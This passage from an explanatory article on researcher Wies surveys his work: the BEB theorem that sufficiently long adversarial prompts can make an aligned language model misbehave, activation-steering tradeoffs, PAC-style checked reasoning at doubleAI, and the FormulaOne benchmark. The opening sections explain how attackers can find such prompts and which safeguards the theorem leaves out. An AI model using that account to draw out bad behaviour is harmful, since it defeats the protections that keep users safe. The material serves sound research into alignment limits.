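The most obvious objection to the theorem is to its assumption that a language model is a mixture. Wolf and colleagues reply that one can express any language model as a mixture, for instance by sorting its training sources into better and worse ones. That is true, but the theorem also requires the two components to stay distinguishable as the prompt grows, and P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt. The second condition is hard for any real source of text to meet. Wolf and colleagues loosen the first by showing that the gap between the components may shrink as the prompt grows, provided it doesn't shrink too quickly. They also found that a simple classifier could separate good from bad statements by the model's internal vectors with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. This shows that the vectors carry information about the difference,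 but not that the model's output is a mixture of two kinds of writer.

An attacker must also be able to find such a prompt. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts typical of P₋ will work, so the attacker doesn't need one rare string. The attacker has no access to P₋, but the experiment worked with an imperfect substitute. This shows that attackers can find such prompts for Llama 2, whose weights are public, but it is weaker evidence for a model whose weights are secret.

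The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly zero, but standard training doesn't reach zero. A later paper from Apple, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. It starts from the usual goal of training, which is to raise a reward r while penalising distance from the original model. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. That factor is never zero, so an answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. This kind of training therefore doesn't completely remove bad answers, although the fact that they remain possible doesn't by itself mean there is a component with the properties BEB requires.

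Despite the similar title, the Apple paper bounds a different quantity. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate the largest average gain in reward for a given distance from the original model, measured by how far its probabilities have moved. This maximum equals λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the distances in both directions. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N sampling came close to the limit, while two common reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. BEB concerns the worst prompt, so a model could reach the Apple limit on average gain and still be made to misbehave by a prompt of a few sentences.

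Real models accept prompts of limited length, and Wolf and colleagues agree that such a limit could in theory protect a model. Given the prompt lengths they measured, though, the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make most assistants useless.

The theorem also covers only the model, while a deployed system may include a separate filter that reads the prompt or the answer. The only outside check that BEB covers is best-of-N sampling, which always returns one of the N answers. The theorem does not cover a filter that can return nothing, or any method that changes the model's internal activity while it runs. This seems to be the most important limit on what the result means in practice, and the authors recommended work on methods that change internal activity.

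### Steering and its cost

In January 2024, Wolf, Wies and colleagues published *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, which studies what happens when a developer adds a vector to a model's internal activations at several layers. The title originally ended in "Representation Engineering", another name for steering. To find the vector, the researchers ran 128 pairs of contrasting texts through the model and looked for the main direction in which its activations differed. A coefficient r sets the vector's size.

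For alignment, Wolf and colleagues assume that the vector pushes the model toward good answers and away from bad ones by at least a fixed margin. The odds of a good answer then grow exponentially with r, much as the odds of P₋ grow with the length of a prompt in BEB. If B₀ is the score without steering and k is a constant, the new score is at least

tanh(k·r + arctanh(B₀))

This S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle and levels off near +1. If the model starts out almost always bad, the curve is flat at first.

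Helpfulness here means the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. For such a question the vector acts as noise, making some wrong answers more likely relative to the right one and others less likely. A shift of size x multiplies the relative weight of one wrong answer by eˣ and of another by e⁻ˣ. The average of these two factors is about 1 + x²/2, so the first-order effects cancel and a loss proportional to r² remains.

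Halving the vector therefore keeps about half the gain in alignment, with about a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. If a vector raised the alignment score by 0.8 and lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, one half as large would raise the score by 0.4 and lower accuracy by 2 points.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without alignment training. They steered the unaligned versions toward refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and the aligned versions in the opposite direction, using 100 test items for each behaviour. They measured helpfulness with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exams, in international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. For Llama 2 13B chat, they also used the programming test HumanEval. The curves had roughly the predicted shapes. On Llama 2, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough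 to turn the score from negative to positive for every behaviour, with a loss of helpfulness that the researchers describe as "not too great". With very large vectors, accuracy on four-choice questions fell toward 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

The experiments support the shapes better than the constants. The researchers got values of k from 0.5 to 3 by fitting it to the alignment curves, but 0.1 to 0.4 by measuring it directly. Only the experiments support the case for small vectors, because the helpfulness theorem gives an upper limit on accuracy and can't show that a loss is small. The useful range of coefficients may also be narrow. The researchers estimate that the loss becomes strong somewhere between 1 and 10, and 2.5 is already within that interval.

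Wolf and colleagues also derive a guarantee that for any prompt, a large enough vector produces a good answer, which BEB rules out for a fixed model. The guarantee depends on the vector still separating good answers from bad ones after that prompt, which an attacker would try to prevent. A very large vector also makes the model nearly useless, even though it is safe.

Other researchers have since compared steering with its alternatives. Wolf and colleagues report that a study at Anthropic found similar trends when it steered Claude 3 Sonnet. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and counted which method came out ahead:

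| Steering compared with | Control of behaviour: better / equal / worse | Keeping general abilities: better / equal / worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |

The last cell goes against Wolf and colleagues' expectation that fine-tuning would damage helpfulness less than steering. However, the counts probably overstate how well steering performs because, as Wehner and colleagues warn, most of the comparisons come from papers that propose a steering method. AxBench, a thorough comparison of several methods, found that prompting controlled content better than steering did. The survey still lists preserving general abilities among the problems to solve before steering is practical.

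### The view of AI safety in these papers

In the 2023 paper, Wolf and colleagues call the need for robust alignment methods "pressing". They mention that year's public calls to halt the development of language models, but neither endorse nor reject them. They argue that training and prompting can make bad behaviour rare, but a user can undo both, so developers also need ways to control a model while it runs. The 2024 paper presents steering as one such method and quantifies its drawbacks. Both papers are joint work, so Wies may not share every part of this position.

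## Since 2023: doubleAI and Wies's present role

AA-I Technologies, now called doubleAI, started in Jerusalem in August 2023. According to Globes, Wies was one of a founding team of seven. The others were Shashua, Levine, Sharir, Gal Beniamini, the mathematician Nathan Linial, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a learning theorist who was also Mobileye's chief technology officer.

Press accounts differ slightly on Wies's role. Ynetnews names Wies as a co-founder. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2 December 2026) names Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz as the founders and lists Wies among the senior researchers from Shashua's university laboratories who joined them. Neither article gives Wies a job title, so "co-founder and researcher" is about as exact a description as possible. doubleAI has raised more than $220 million, most recently at a valuation of $1 billion.

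### Reasoning in checked steps

*Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory behind the company's approach. Artificial Expert Intelligence (AEI) is their name for systems meant to reason with an expert's precision in a specific field. Wies is sixth of the nine authors and is credited with "Methodology, Investigation, Software". Only Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are credited with the formal analysis, so the theorems are probably mostly theirs.

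The paper uses two terms from psychology. System 1 is instinctive thinking, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare to a language model's immediate answer. System 2 is reflective thinking, which they compare to newer reasoning models. In those models, one component proposes the next step, another scores the proposals, and a search explores the promising ones. The scoring component does not change after training, so the model cannot make its steps more reliable when it meets a hard new problem. The proposed System 3 tests each step on examples while it works on the problem, and can make a step more reliable by testing it on more examples.

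Reliability matters because errors accumulate. If εᵢ is the chance that step i is wrong and the steps are independent, the chance that all k steps are right is

(1 − ε₁) · (1 − ε₂) · … · (1 − ε_k) ≈ e^(−(ε₁ + … + ε_k))

If each step of a reasoning chain is 99% reliable, a 20-step chain succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step chain only about 37%. For a 20-step chain to succeed 99% of the time, each step must be about 99.95% reliable, or one error in 2,000 steps. Chess programs and theorem provers avoid this problem because fixed rules exclude invalid steps, but most reasoning has no such rules.

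A system can split a problem bottom-up or top-down. In the bottom-up approach, it adds one small function at a time, and each can use the results of earlier ones. In the top-down approach, it writes the main procedure first, using helper functions that it fills in later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the difference with merge sort, which orders a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. A bottom-up solution needs a separate step for every merge, so a longer list needs a different solution. A top-down solution needs only a main function and one "merge" helper that it calls repeatedly. However, the system also needs a slow but correct version of the helper to test the main function before the helper is finished.

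The testing works like PAC learning. At each step the system proposes P candidate functions, each with a validator that checks whether the function's output is correct. It runs the candidates on m random problems and keeps those that pass every time. If m is at least ln(P/δ)/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ every surviving candidate has an error rate of at most ε.

For a complete bottom-up solution with at most k steps and a total error of at most ε, the number of test problems is

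m ≥ (2k/ε) · ln(P·k/δ)

With 20 steps, 100 candidates per step, a total error of 5% and 99% confidence, this comes to about 9,800 test problems. The number of test problems grows slightly faster than the number of steps, so long chains remain feasible if tests take few resources. The proof adds up the error rates of the steps instead of multiplying their success rates, so the steps don't have to be independent. For 20 steps at 99% reliability, it guarantees a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 82% for independent steps.

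The theorems assume two kinds of check and don't show how to build either. The validator has to judge each step's output correctly. A second check, the "decomposition oracle", has to confirm that if every step in the plan does what it should, the final answer will be right for all but a small share of problems. Without it, the system could carry out every step of a wrong plan correctly. For algorithms, a slow brute-force calculation can often serve as the validator, and in science an experiment might. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that both checks will be harder to get in poorly understood fields. If the system finds no solution that passes, it should answer "I don't know".

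The proof also seems to have a gap. It treats the candidates at each step as independent of the test problems, but later candidates build on steps that passed those same tests. A system that reuses one set of test problems may therefore need more of them than the formula gives. Drawing new problems for each step would largely fix this. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

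The 2022 work on intermediate steps, which Wies led, also splits a task into parts and adds up their errors. In that work, the training data supplied both the split and the correct result of every step. In PAC reasoning, the system looks for a split during use, and validators replace the labelled results. This requires someone to be able to check the steps, which is often easier than solving them in advance. Of the two papers, only the 2022 one proves that some tasks are practically unlearnable without the steps.

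### FormulaOne

*FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on problems that need long chains of correct reasoning. Wies is seventh of the thirteen authors.

The problems are about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with edges joining some of them. Each problem specifies a property, and the model has to write a program that adds up the weights of all the sets of vertices with that property. Suppose three vertices in a row weigh 1, 2 and 4, and the property is that every vertex outside the set is next to one inside it. Five sets qualify: the middle vertex alone, each of the three pairs, and all three vertices together. Their total weight is 23. One sample problem allows up to 94 vertices, which have about 2 × 10²⁸ possible sets, so a program can't try them all.

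The properties come from monadic second-order logic, a formal language for statements about vertices, edges and sets of them. Bruno Courcelle proved in 1990 that, on graphs similar enough to a tree, every property in this language has an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the graph's size. Researchers can therefore write new formulas almost without limit and know that each has an efficient solution. The group's software turns each formula into a plain English description, a brute-force checker for small graphs and a set of tests.

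An efficient solution processes the graph a few vertices at a time and keeps a table of the information it still needs about the part already covered. In the example, each vertex being processed is in the set, outside it but next to a member, or outside it with no neighbour in the set so far. For harder properties, it is difficult to work out what the table should contain. The program gives wrong answers if it discards too much information, and it counts a set twice if it records that set in two ways.

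Beniamini and colleagues wrote out the solution to one of the hard problems and counted at least 15 interdependent steps. They suspect that this depth is the main reason models fail. That is plausible, because if a model had a 75% chance of getting each of 15 independent steps right, it would get all of them right only about 1% of the time.

The benchmark has 120 hard problems and 100 easier warm-up problems. At launch, OpenAI's o3 and o3-Pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved one of the hard problems, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy solved none. Both o3 and Gemini had ten attempts at each problem. All four models received three worked examples and had to write only five functions, because the group's software handled the rest. They did much better on the warm-up problems.

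These scores are from July 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The comparison with people is also weaker than Beniamini and colleagues suggest. They write that a human with o3's ranking in programming contests should score highly on the hard problems, but they give no human scores.

### What the refutation of SETH changes

Beniamini and colleagues also claimed that an AI could refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) by finding a much faster algorithm for certain problems in the benchmark. SETH is a conjecture about SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Informally, it holds that no algorithm for SAT is much faster than trying every assignment. If SETH was true, the best known algorithms for many of the benchmark's problems were also the best possible. In the three-vertex example, the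 table has up to 3ʷ entries when w vertices are in view, and Daniel Lokshtanov, Dániel Marx and Saket Saurabh had proved in 2011 that, under SETH, no algorithm could replace the 3 in the running time with a smaller number.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted SETH by another route, disproving the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, which SETH implies. That hypothesis held that even 3-SAT, a restricted form of the problem, needs exponential time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed one of the two hypotheses and have now lost that support.

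The known algorithms for FormulaOne's problems may therefore not be the best possible. The refutation doesn't automatically provide better ones, because the 2011 theorems turn a faster graph algorithm into a faster SAT algorithm, not the reverse. A faster graph algorithm would still be a contribution but would no longer overturn a central conjecture. The benchmark's scoring stays the same, since the tests have the same correct answers and allow up to 100 times the expected running time of a known solution.

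### Results in 2026

In March, Schweiger (2026) reported on WarpSpeed, doubleAI's system for writing fast code, in *doubleAI Claims 3.6x Speedup Over NVIDIA's GPU Code*. WarpSpeed rewrote the core routines of cuGraph, Nvidia's software library for analysing graphs on graphics chips. The new versions were on average 3.6 times as fast as the originals by Nvidia's engineers, and every routine doubleAI tested became faster.

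In October doubleAI announced a result in graph theory. Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* (2026) describes it as a solution to the "longest path problem", but it is about short cycles. The girth of a graph is the length of its shortest cycle, and a graph is d-regular if every vertex has exactly d neighbours. Kadria and Roditty (2026), in *A Tight Space Lower Bound for Pivot-Based Distance Oracles*, give the exact statement. Let d = q³ + 1, where q is a power of a prime number. Then for arbitrarily large n there is an explicit d-regular graph with n vertices and

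girth ≥ (8/5) · log_(d−1)(n) − C

where C depends only on d. The best earlier constant was 4/3, from a 1988 construction by Alexander Lubotzky, Ralph Phillips and Peter Sarnak.

No construction can have a constant above 2. Around any vertex, a graph without short cycles branches like a tree, so the number of vertices within reach multiplies by d − 1 at each step. After about log_(d−1)(n) steps, the graph runs out of new vertices and some branches must meet, closing a cycle of at most about twice that length. For d = 9 and about a billion vertices, leaving out the constant C, the old construction gives a girth of about 13 and the new one 16, while the limit is 20. The result is a large improvement on an old record, but it is still not known whether any construction reaches 2.

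Kadria and Roditty have already used the new graphs to study a common type of data structure for estimating distances in a network with m edges. If its estimates never exceed three times the true distance, the structure needs roughly m^1.5 space, assuming that graphs with a constant of 2 exist. With doubleAI's graphs, they proved a lower bound of roughly m^1.4 without that assumption.

They credit the construction to a technical report whose only listed author is "Double Agent", the company's AI system, so there is no basis for crediting Wies. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап бросил вызов гигантам ИИ-индустрии в решении математических задач* (2026), the system checked its work in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the whole project cost $2,000. A human scientist chose the direction of the search and checked the conditions.

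Lean is the kind of validator that the AEI paper calls for, and few fields other than mathematics have one. Shashua similarly said in a Hebrew interview with Assaf Gilead, *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על* (2026), that AI's advance in mathematics has not yet spread to software, physics and chemistry because those fields lack complete verification.

Later in October the company released Maxwell, a model for code. According to Globes' *Amnon Shashua’s doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026), Maxwell is meant to cut customers' computing costs by reducing their need for graphics chips.

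### Connection to the alignment research

None of this work directly continues the alignment research. Neither the AEI paper nor the FormulaOne paper deals with harmful behaviour, and Wolf, who led the alignment papers, is not an author of either. The two lines of work did overlap, since the steering paper came out in January 2024, five months after the company was founded.

PAC reasoning addresses a related problem: how far to trust a model's long chain of reasoning. Its guarantee covers problems drawn at random from the same source as the test problems, whereas BEB concerns a user who looks for the worst possible prompt. A system that errs on 1% of random problems might fail on every problem an attacker chooses. The checks also establish only that an answer is correct, so a correct answer to a dangerous question would pass them all.
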